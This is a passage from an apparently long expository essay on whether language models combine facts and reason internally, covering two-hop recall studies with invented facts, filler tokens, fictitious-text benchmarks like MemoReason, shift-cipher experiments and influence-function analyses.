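One possible cause of the difference between countries and years is that ordinary text often uses facts about countries as second hops, as in "the capital of the country where she was born", but rarely mentions what else happened in someone's birth year. In small models trained from scratch, failures came from facts that had never served as a second hop. That finding fits this explanation, but countries and years also differ in many other ways.

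Even with the filter, a model may have memorised some answers. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024, revised 2025), Balesni, Korbak and Evans think memorisation explains much, but not all, of the success on questions about real facts. To avoid this problem, they used invented facts.

### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues made up 693 sets of three names, with two facts linking the names in each set. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born.

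They fine-tuned four models on these facts: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. For 450 of the sets, the training data included both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once without, to teach the models to combine facts without writing out the steps. For the other 243 sets, they trained the models only on the single facts and kept the two-hop questions for the test. They wrote every question in 30 ways so that the models would learn the fact rather than one wording of it.

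The models learned the single facts and could answer most of the new two-hop questions when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance. The researchers could measure answer probabilities in two of the models, and both gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another test question. The models therefore showed no sign of having connected Russ with Showing, even weakly.

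Balesni and colleagues tried two fixes on Llama. The first addressed the timing problem, which arises when a model stores the first fact in a later layer than the second. They point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be stored in a workable order, so this problem alone should leave accuracy near 50%, not at chance. They still trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, then trained all the layers on two-hop questions. The model's predictions improved slightly but stayed close to chance.

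The second repair rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10, at the end of the text describing that entity. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new test questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether later layers would use the bridge entity if it were represented there.

Accuracy did rise above zero when the two facts always appeared in the same training document, but this is weaker evidence of composition than it may seem. Balesni and colleagues suggest that such a document teaches the model a shortcut, which is to predict the city (Showing) directly from the person (Russ). A model that merely associated each person with any city in the same document would also beat chance, so a fair baseline would be a random choice among those cities.

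Llama also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with facts about 10 other sets. In that case it didn't have to recall anything from its weights.

### One invented fact and one real one

In their last experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented only the first fact. For instance, they taught Llama that the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person, is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language. The answer is Martin Odersky, and Llama could have learned in pretraining that he created Scala.

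They repeated this with 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, covering favourite languages, countries of birth and other links to real things. Across 63 types of two-hop question, Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written steps. If all those correct answers came from questions where it recalled the real fact, it combined the two facts in around 31% of such questions (0.20/0.65), before any allowance for guessing.

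This is stronger evidence than a much higher score on famous singers would be. Nadia doesn't exist, so no page in the pretraining data can connect her with Odersky. The fine-tuning data didn't mention him either, and it contained no two-hop questions from which the model might have learned the answer. A guess based on "creator of a programming language" would be the same for every fictional person, and the researchers compared the results with a baseline of randomly reassigned answers. Only Scala links Nadia to Odersky rather than to the creator of some other language.

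A surname could give away a person's country. Nadia Virtanen has a Finnish surname and also appears as an example of someone born in Finland. If other names gave similar hints, a model could answer some questions about a person's country without using the invented fact. The Scala questions don't have this problem, because a surname doesn't indicate someone's favourite programming language.

The result also does not show when the model makes the connection. The model might recall Scala while reading the question and then look up its creator, as multi-step inference requires. Or fine-tuning might have already added some of Scala's associations, including Odersky, to the model's representation of Nadia. Replacing Scala with another language in the hidden states, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas, would help distinguish these possibilities.

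### Why two invented facts might fail

Balesni and colleagues' main explanation is that the model learns to represent the bridge entity in two separate ways. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce a representation that leads it to output "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to look up a city from the representation formed by reading "Hay". Nothing in training forces these two representations to match. Writing "Hay" out before answering avoids the mismatch because the model then reads the name as input.

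This could also explain why storing the facts in the right order didn't help. The upper layers may have held Hay's birthplace, but in a form the model could retrieve only from the written name.

Such a mismatch should affect real facts too, yet Llama could use Scala. One difference is that Scala appears in a lot of text, both as the answer to questions and as the subject of facts, whereas Hay appears in only two facts and sometimes one two-hop question. A model may need training on an entity in many roles before it represents that entity the same way in all of them. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their data contained few two-hop questions per single fact, and that small models have needed a higher ratio to learn to combine facts.

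Small models had trouble with new second hops, so another possible explanation is that the model succeeded on the Scala question because only the first hop is new. If so, it should fail when the first fact is real and the second is invented, such as an invented fact about the creator of a real language.

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning stores facts differently from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the contrast, since the invented half of the Scala question was also learned through fine-tuning. They found that the number of rewordings, the learning rate and the length of training didn't account for it either, and they leave the cause open.

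### Unrelated facts joined by a number

Questions about real facts can also make shortcuts harder if they join things that people have no reason to mention together. An example is "Which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The number 86 links the two facts, and a page about Tesla is unlikely to mention radon.

In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions in this style and 34% of three-hop questions without written steps. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%, and GPT-4, from 2023, 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

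The questions were designed to limit shortcuts. Each template had many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The steps in a question came from unrelated subjects. The set also avoided descriptions that work as a second name for the bridge entity, such as "the 17th US president" for Andrew Johnson. The two appear together so often that a model might treat them as the same item, which would make the question closer to a one-hop question.

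Missing knowledge explains few of the failures, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Surprisingly, it did worse than the older Opus 4 when it had to answer immediately.

Scores still depended on which facts the questions used. On a subset of questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. A difference of a few points between two models on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence about their general ability to combine facts.

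### What filler tokens add

The headline figures include some help. After each question came a list of numbers counting from 1 to 300, which had nothing to do with the answer. Without this filler, both models did worse:

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

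Repeating the question several times helped about as much as adding filler. The table shows 46% for Gemini when it answered straight after the question, though some readers took the 60% to be that figure. The reasoning is still latent with filler, because the filler is fixed in advance, so the model can't write an intermediate result into it and can process the whole prompt in a single forward pass.

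Filler tokens give the model more positions to work in parallel, but they don't make the network deeper. A result formed in layer 20 at one token is available only to layers above 20 at later tokens, so filler doesn't lengthen the longest possible chain of steps. With the extra positions, the model may attempt the same lookup several times, or combine information that it had not combined by the end of the question. Repeating the question also lets the model process the second copy with the whole of the first available.

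Gemini's scores are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. The test supplied the start of each reply and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, but the model could still have reasoned without the service reporting it. Its near-chance score on four-hop questions makes this unlikely, since hidden written steps should have helped there too.

### Recall in sequence and recall in parallel

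Models did much better when the two facts could be recalled independently. When asked for the sum of two numbers, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89.0% of the time and Opus 4.5 85.7%. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle with such questions, and chose as a test the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Both models answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

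On similar questions that asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, Gemini's accuracy fell to 36.0% and Opus 4.5's to 7.3%. The periodic table is well known, but these questions are hard because the model can't look up the element until it has finished the addition. Small transformers showed the same contrast between comparing two entities and chaining two facts.

Chaining is also much easier for a large model when it doesn't have to recall anything. When the prompt listed the possible values for every hop in tables and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 got every two-hop and three-hop problem right, and more than 75% of four-hop problems.

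Smaller models can fail even then. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (November 2026), from the same series as the work on grade-school mathematics, tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens. The prompt listed three people's birth years, then three other people, each described as born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

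Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did noticeably better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Other wordings and answer formats made no real difference. If a model solves a share c of the questions and guesses on the rest with a one-in-three chance of being right, then c + (1 − c)/3 = 0.5, so even the best of these models would be chaining the two statements on only about a quarter of the questions. A model can therefore be fluent without reliably having this ability, which may need larger models, more training or both.

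### Longer chains in later models

Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra handled longer chains. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 puzzles and gave each one at least 20 times to Astra and to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Subramani instructed the models to give the answer as their first token, and OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens for any response. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every puzzle.

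Four of the puzzles form a series. Each asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and the puzzles differ in how they identify that city.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
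| As the capital farthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The series suggests that the number of hops matters as well as the rarity of the facts, because Astra's largest drop came from the last change, which added only Einstein's birthplace, one of the better-known facts in the chain.

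The figures are informal, as Subramani says. Repeating one question 20 times shows how consistently a model answers that question, not how it would do on 20 different ones. Guessing could also help more than on a typical two-hop question, because most surnames have between 4 and 10 letters. A model that ignored the airport could choose among seven elements and be right about one time in seven. That might account for some of Sol's 30% on the shortest version, but it can't account for Astra's 100%. However, a model that happened to favour the right element would do better on all four versions. Changing the inventor along with the city would remove that advantage.

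*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested the same model on 37 sets of tasks without written reasoning. On one set, n-hop lookup, Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions, which had chains of up to 10 hops. The name suggests that the prompt supplies the items to look up. If so, this result is like Opus 4.5's success on tables and does not show recall of stored facts. Adding 500 filler tokens still raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%.

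Astra's design may explain part of the improvement. It reportedly uses a looped transformer, the design that let small models use new second hops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from a remark by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI that Astra uses three or four loops. Subramani suggests that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers, which fits the results from small models.

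OpenAI's explanation, according to Subramani, is that Astra is more intelligent in general. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, also thinks looping deserves little of the credit and calls it a tiny architectural tweak. Comparing Astra and Sol can't show how much looping contributes, because they may also differ in size, training data and much else. That would require two models trained on the same text, one looped and one not, with the same amount of computation for each token.

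## How answers depend on the training data

A model that reconstructs its answers from pretraining data should do better on questions that resemble that data. Researchers studying two-hop recall removed one kind of resemblance by using questions whose first and last items don't appear together in the training data. Training a small model on invented facts removes nearly all resemblance. Researchers can also measure how much resemblance helps by disguising familiar problems, comparing common tasks with rare ones, or estimating which training documents made an answer more likely.

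### The same problem in disguise

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), an early test, changed the rules of familiar tasks. One task was addition in base 9, where 5 + 7 is written 13 instead of 12. Models had some success with the changed rules but did clearly worse than with the usual ones. Part of that gap may exist only because the changed tasks are harder. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) avoided most of this problem by keeping the task the same and putting new names and numbers into 100 templates based on GSM8K. Models generally scored lower on the new versions.

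The same approach is harder to apply to questions about longer texts. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) criticises an earlier benchmark, CofCA, for using different passages and questions in its factual and fictitious halves. One half may have been harder, which could explain the whole gap in performance between them. The fictitious questions also had no matching factual versions, so nobody could check whether a wrong answer was the remembered answer to a factual version.

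MemoReason, from September 2026, pairs real texts with fictitious versions of them. The researchers took 100 texts, mostly the opening sections of Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, and used 12 questions about each. They made 10 fictitious versions of every text by replacing its names, numbers and dates. Rules kept events in the same order and related numbers consistent. For example, if a text reports 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the new numbers must also add up. An AI model drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them, changing almost half of the question-answer pairs.

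In one fictitious text, a country called Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and gets its current system of government in 1949. The passage looks like a disguised account of France, where the dates would be 1944 and 1958. When asked how many years separate the two events, a model should answer 11 if it subtracts the dates in the passage and 14 if it recalls the original. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 9.

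Some questions are extractive, meaning the text states the answer. The others need arithmetic, reasoning about time, or another kind of inference. Each type includes questions whose answers change with the replacements, questions whose answers stay the same, and questions the text doesn't answer, which the model should decline. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost on the fictitious texts. The last column shows how often a wrong answer to a reasoning question matched the original, factual answer.

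| Model | Reasoning, answer changes | Reasoning, answer stays | Extractive, answer changes | Errors matching the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8 | −1.7 | −3.1 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −8.0 | +0.4 | −7.8 | 1.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −7.0 | −3.3 | −7.0 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −6.6 | −1.6 | −5.0 | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | −6.5 | −4.2 | −5.4 | 2.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | −6.5 | −0.5 | −4.2 | 1.1% |
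| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.6 | +1.5 | −1.9 | 3.2% |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | −8.1 | −3.2 | −9.3 | 1.0% |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | −7.8 | −6.0 | −6.0 | 2.5% |

Every model lost accuracy on reasoning questions whose answers changed, and all nine drops were statistically significant. Accuracy fell most on inference questions, by 15.7 points for OLMo-3 7B Instruct.

### Why the models rarely gave the old answer

Tighidet and colleagues use these errors to test whether models skip the reasoning and recall a stored answer, which they call the Strong Parametric Shortcut Hypothesis. A model that did this should often give the factual answer to a fictitious question, such as 14 years for Velanthor. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the errors on reasoning questions were factual answers of this kind.

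The new names could explain why so few errors matched the original answer, since "Velanthor" should not lead a model to recall facts about France. To test this, the researchers ran four of the models on texts that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The share of errors that matched the original answer was still only 2.0% to 3.2%. Some of these matches may be coincidences, because the replacement numbers came from ranges around the originals.

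This is good evidence that direct recall is not the main source of error, though memory may still contribute. On the original texts, the remembered and computed answers are the same, so memory could settle the answer when the model's reading of the text is inconclusive. A model that lost this help on the fictitious texts would make more mistakes without ever giving the old answer. But when the names stayed real and the numbers changed, the same memory should have pulled the model towards the old answer. The model rarely gave that answer, which suggests that the pull is usually weak.

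Real names left in a partly fictitious text may lead models to recall facts that conflict with it, and the scores hint at this effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% over all questions on the real texts, 91.9% when 80% of the names and numbers were fictitious, and 92.3% when all of them were. Five of the other six models in this comparison also scored slightly higher on fully fictitious texts than at their lowest point. But these gains were all under one point, and the researchers don't claim that they are significant.

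### What a drop in accuracy means

When the answers changed, accuracy averaged over the nine models fell by 7.2 points on reasoning questions and by 5.5 points on extractive questions. Extractive questions require no derivation, so a large part of the loss may come from finding and reproducing information in an unfamiliar text. This is a reason not to treat the lost points as the share of answers that a model had been reciting.

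Suppose a question requires two statements from the text, and a model always combines them correctly. It picks out each statement correctly 98% of the time in a familiar text and 94% of the time in an unfamiliar one. Its accuracy falls from 0.98² = 96% to 0.94² = 88%. That drop is as large as most of those in the table, even though the model performs the same inference on both texts and only its retrieval from the prompt has become less reliable.

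Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered 92.3% of questions correctly on the fully fictitious texts, and it can't have remembered facts about places and people that didn't exist. This figure overstates how much the model derived, because the 12 questions per text include some with unchanged answers and some that a model should decline. Even so, a model that could only recite remembered facts would score far lower.

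Scores on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same fell by only 2.1 points on average, although the texts of these questions changed just as much. The drop was significant for three of the nine models. It may therefore be harder for models to produce an unfamiliar answer than to read an unfamiliar text. Questions with unchanged answers may also be easier to guess, which would hide some of the effect of changing the text.

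If performance did not drop, that would not prove inference either. A model could learn to subtract two dates whenever a question asks how many years passed, without checking that they are the right dates, and this would work as well for Velanthor as for France. Altered problems therefore show which changes affect a procedure's answers, but not whether it produces intermediate results.

### Rewritten code

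Computer code allows a similar test, because a program can receive new inputs while its logic stays the same. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a software test with the expected result hidden, and the model has to work out the result by following calls through several files. The tests come from public Python projects, so a model may have read the expected result in training. To counter this, the researchers rewrote inputs and outputs without changing the logic.

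All seven models did worse on the rewritten versions, including DeepSeek-R1, which had the best score on the task. It reached 69.1% when the prompt supplied exactly the relevant files. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on memorisation. That is plausible for software tests, where the question and the answer often sit on the same line of a public file. But as with the fictitious texts, the drop could have another cause, since models may also be less reliable at tracing unusual values through a program.

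Direct recall was much more obvious in another study of code. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions that developers had posted on the help site Stack Overflow. Accuracy was around 58%, and high-scoring answers often reproduced the Stack Overflow reply word for word. The models did worse on questions posted after their training data ended. Other differences in the newer questions may explain that drop, but the copied wording is hard to explain without recall.

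This result is compatible with MemoReason's low rate of recalled answers. The Stack Overflow questions had appeared online with accepted answers, so a model could store them together. MemoReason's questions were new, though they covered famous subjects. A model could have learned when France was liberated and when its present republic began from text that never gave the number of years between them. Models seem much more likely to recite an answer when their training text contained it in the form the question requires.

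### A cipher with three sources of error

Frequency studies keep the problem unchanged and compare cases that appear more or less often in a model's training data. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often the names in their texts appeared in the training data of OLMo-3 7B Think, which can be searched. Changing the names did not clearly reduce the model's accuracy more on texts with more common names (a correlation of −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.03). However, name counts are a crude measure, and the texts also differed in many other ways.

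Ciphers allow a much more controlled test. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. Decoding "FDW" with a shift of 3 means counting back three places from each letter, so F becomes C, D becomes A and W becomes T, giving "CAT". The procedure is the same for any shift and any word. But a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12, because some online communities use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

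McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-4 the same sentence encoded with a shift of 13 and with a shift of 12. It decoded the first perfectly, as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." For the second it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent but wrong. GPT-4 was also more accurate when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words (51%) than when it was an unlikely one (13%). McCoy and colleagues attribute both effects to training on next-word prediction, which favours common tasks and probable text even when a task has exactly one right answer.

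Neither effect shows whether the model also carries out steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, separated the possibilities by also varying the number of steps. A model can decode a shift of k by moving each letter back k places or forward 26 − k places, so the shortest route takes min(k, 26 − k) steps. If each step can go wrong, accuracy should fall as the shift increases to 13, then rise for larger shifts.

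The table shows the results expected for "CAT" if counting errors were the only factor and each step succeeded 98% of the time. The 98% is only for illustration.

| Shift | Cipher text | Fewest steps per letter | Steps in the word | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | FDW | 3 | 9 | 83% |
| 12 | OMF | 12 | 36 | 48% |
| 13 | PNG | 13 | 39 | 45% |
| 25 | BZS | 1 | 3 | 94% |

On this account, 13 should be the hardest shift, but it would be the easiest for a model that relied on memory, because it is the most common. If the likelihood of the answer mattered, "CAT" would be easier than a nonsense string that takes the same number of steps.

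### Separating the three in GPT-4

Prabhakar and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B on decoding shift ciphers, using all 25 shifts and seven-letter strings that ranged from ordinary words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 failed completely at most shifts without writing out its steps, but averaged 32% accuracy when it wrote one decoded letter per line.

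All three patterns appeared together. Accuracy fell as the shift grew and recovered between 20 and 25, as the shortest-route account predicts, but it also rose sharply at 13. Likely words were easier throughout. To check that the effects were separate, the researchers fitted a logistic regression for GPT-4, which estimates how several factors jointly change the odds of a correct answer:

log odds of a correct answer = a + b₁ log P(answer) + b₂ (frequency of the shift) + b₃ k + b₄ min(k, 26 − k) + b₅ log P(cipher text)

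All the factors except the probability of the cipher text had a significant effect.

The three influences are even clearer in the written letters. The table compares a shift of 4, which is uncommon but needs few steps, with a shift of 13. Each column covers 100 strings.

| | Shift 4, likely words | Shift 13, likely words | Shift 4, nonsense | Shift 13, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All letters right in the working | 26 | 16 | 21 | 16 |
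| Final answer right | 53 | 70 | 8 | 26 |
| Letters wrong, final answer right | 34 | 55 | 1 | 19 |
| Letters right, final answer wrong | 7 | 1 | 14 | 9 |

GPT-4 wrote the correct letters slightly less often at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 4, as we would expect if longer counts produce more errors, although differences of this size could be chance. Yet its final answers were better at 13. With nonsense strings, GPT-4 recovered from wrong letters 19 times at a shift of 13 and only once at a shift of 4. It could have repaired a misspelt likely word by choosing the nearest real one, but nonsense strings can't be guessed that way. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for 13, the common shift, GPT-4 could also get the answer directly from the cipher text.

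This second route skips the counting, but it is not the recall of a stored answer, because "xcbrouw" in a shift of 13 is unlikely to appear in any training text. GPT-4 had probably learned which letters pair up, such as A with N and B with O. A person who knows the pairs by heart can also decode new strings without counting. The spike at 13 therefore shows that familiarity can replace some steps of a general procedure while the rest remain.

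The evidence for genuine steps is less direct, because nobody observed the counting for each letter and weaker associations could produce similar results. Letters close together in the alphabet appear together more often in text, so a model that merely associated nearby letters would also do worse at larger distances. At shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 often moved the right number of places in the wrong direction. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute this to confusion between counting back and counting forward, but an association that captured distance without direction could produce the same errors.

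A parallel task shows that GPT-4 could perform the general operation. When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, decoding became ordinary arithmetic, and the model was right almost every time. Its difficulty with letters came from applying a procedure to unfamiliar material, much as it did with the fictitious texts.

### What training for reasoning changed

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the 2023 tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. o1-preview correctly formed acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for the usual first letter, and it did about equally well on shifts of 12 and 13.

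Some of that equality came from tests that had become too easy. When the researchers asked o1 to sort words that all began with the letter i, it did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. On ciphers, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the hidden message was unlikely. For both acronyms and ciphers, it used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version, even where accuracy was nearly the same.

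The likelihood of the answer still had a strong effect. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. McCoy and colleagues suggest that generating text word by word may always favour probable text, or that the model may tend to produce lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer.

Models have improved a lot since o1-preview, so its scores don't show what current models can decode. But the MemoReason results suggest that familiarity still matters. Giving GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, more time to think did not remove its disadvantage on fictitious texts. The gap was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at high effort, and that increase is small enough to be chance.

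### Structure and frequency in the same model

Recent work led by McCoy, who also led the cipher studies of 2023 and 2024, suggests that a model can have a general representation of a problem's structure even if frequency affects its answers. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) described this work briefly in October without giving the paper's title. The paper is very probably McCoy, Soulos and colleagues' *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), which has the same subject and appeared in August with McCoy as first author.

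The paper asks how a vector can record which word plays which part. Simply adding word vectors would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same sum. One solution from cognitive science pairs every item (a filler) with its position (a role) before adding. Suppose A and C have the values 1 and 3, and the first and second positions have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying each letter by its position and adding gives (3, 1) for "CA" and (1, 3) for "AC". In general,

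representation = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for a filler and its role, ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and W and b rescale and shift the result.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the internal representations of seven language models. When they replaced those representations with the equation's output, the models' behaviour stayed largely the same. They could also edit a single role. After they moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

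The equation also worked for combinations missing from the data used to fit it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. This suggests that the models combine words and roles systematically. It doesn't show how they would treat a combination absent from their own training, because their training data surely included many sentences about what scientists do. Representing a sentence's structure also doesn't require deriving anything from it. But the result makes it less likely that the frequency effects reflect a lack of general representations, since a model can represent a problem in a general form and still be biased towards a familiar answer when it generates text.

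### Tracing an answer to documents

The cipher studies estimate exposure from how common a task is on the internet. Influence functions start from the other end, with one answer from one model, and estimate how much each training document contributed to it. The exact way to find out would be to remove the document, train the model again, and compare the probability of the answer. That is hopelessly expensive for a large model. An influence function instead estimates how the answer's probability would change if the document counted slightly more in training:

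influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, and f is the log probability of the answer. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in parameter space that would make the model worse at predicting the document. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, which determines how far the parameters would move. The gradient ∇f converts that movement into a change in the answer's log probability.

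For example, a model with one parameter, θ, might be trained on the numbers 2, 4 and 9. If its loss on a number x is (θ − x)²/2, training sets θ to their mean, 5. To estimate the effect of adding a second 9, we divide the negative of the gradient for the 9 by the curvature, then multiply by the weight of each number, one third. The gradient is 5 − 9 = −4 and the curvature is 1, so the estimate is that θ rises by 4/3, to about 6.33. Actual retraining gives 6, so the estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size.

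Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They couldn't search all the pretraining data, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens. For each model, they ranked these documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions.

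The factual questions were similar to "What is the tallest mountain in the world?" The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations, and the models answered them with written steps. For example, to solve (7 − 4) × 7, the 7B model wrote that 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21. The influence scores apply to the whole written solution.

If a model recalled its solutions, we might expect documents containing the numbers in those solutions to rank high. The researchers searched the top 500 documents (the top 0.01%) for each question. They found the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the 7B model and 30% with the 35B model. For the reasoning questions, they found it twice with the 7B model, both times with the steps in separate documents, and never with the 35B model. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, at least one step did appear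 in the sample of 5 million documents, but ranked below the top 500.

The documents that ranked high often showed how to do the calculation. The top 100 included an explanation of how to find a slope, or code for doing so, for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. A document also tended to have a similar influence on all questions of the same type, even when the numbers differed. This correlation was mostly absent between factual questions, and between control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning.

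Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to these problems is unlike retrieval and closer to a general strategy learned from worked procedures. They also found that individual documents had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual answers, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained.

### How far influence scores can go

The low rank of documents containing the answer is weaker evidence than it looks. An influence score measures the effect of adding one more copy of a document to the training data. Thousands of pages contain the fact that 3 × 7 = 21, so any one of them could be nearly irrelevant even to a model that had memorised the multiplication table. The opening year of a particular library may appear on only a few pages, so each one matters a lot. This objection applies less to the positive finding, because explanations of slopes are also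 common and still ranked high.

Another problem is that the sample of 2.5 billion tokens could have missed the most influential documents for reasoning, if those are very rare. The models might then be relying on a few specific pages after all. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely, because the documents they did find were clearly relevant and the correlations were strong. It would also be strange for a model to depend on rare pages for subtracting and multiplying small numbers.

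The researchers expected influence to be spread more widely for reasoning questions than for factual ones, because a reasoning strategy would draw on many documents. In the 35B model, however, the top-ranked documents held a larger share of the total influence for reasoning questions. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they also consider that the result may be noise.

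The calculation covers only the MLPs' parameters and treats attention as fixed, although the circuits for logic problems in the prompt consist mostly of attention heads. It also leaves out fine-tuning. In a separate check on a fine-tuned 7B model, removing the highest-scoring documents from the fine-tuning data and training again lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, so the scores do identify data that affect accuracy.

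The main limit of this evidence on internal stages is that the scores apply to written text. A page that explains slopes could teach a model either to compute the difference between two numbers in its hidden states or to write "(y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)" and fill in the numbers from the question. Both would count as procedural knowledge and generalise to new points. The study gives good reason to think the models weren't reciting whole solutions, but it can't show where the computation took place.

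### Proofs that no one had written

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result implies other central conjectures in analysis, including the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension.

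No model could have recalled this proof, because no earlier proof existed. That rules out the simplest form of reconstruction more firmly than any disguised problem can, since a disguised problem still follows a familiar template. A model may still recall smaller pieces, much as a mathematician proving a new theorem uses known lemmas and adapts arguments from earlier papers. The slope questions are a modest parallel, since the useful documents supplied a method to apply to the numbers in the problem.

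The proof also doesn't show what happened inside the model. Lean accepts a proof if each line follows from what came before, whether the system planned those lines in its hidden states or wrote and discarded many failed attempts.

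## Whether written reasoning steps carry the computation

Current models do most of their multi-step work in text. A chain of thought often lists relevant facts and then draws a conclusion. This order appears to match the stage hypothesis, but it supports the hypothesis only if the answer depends on the written steps.

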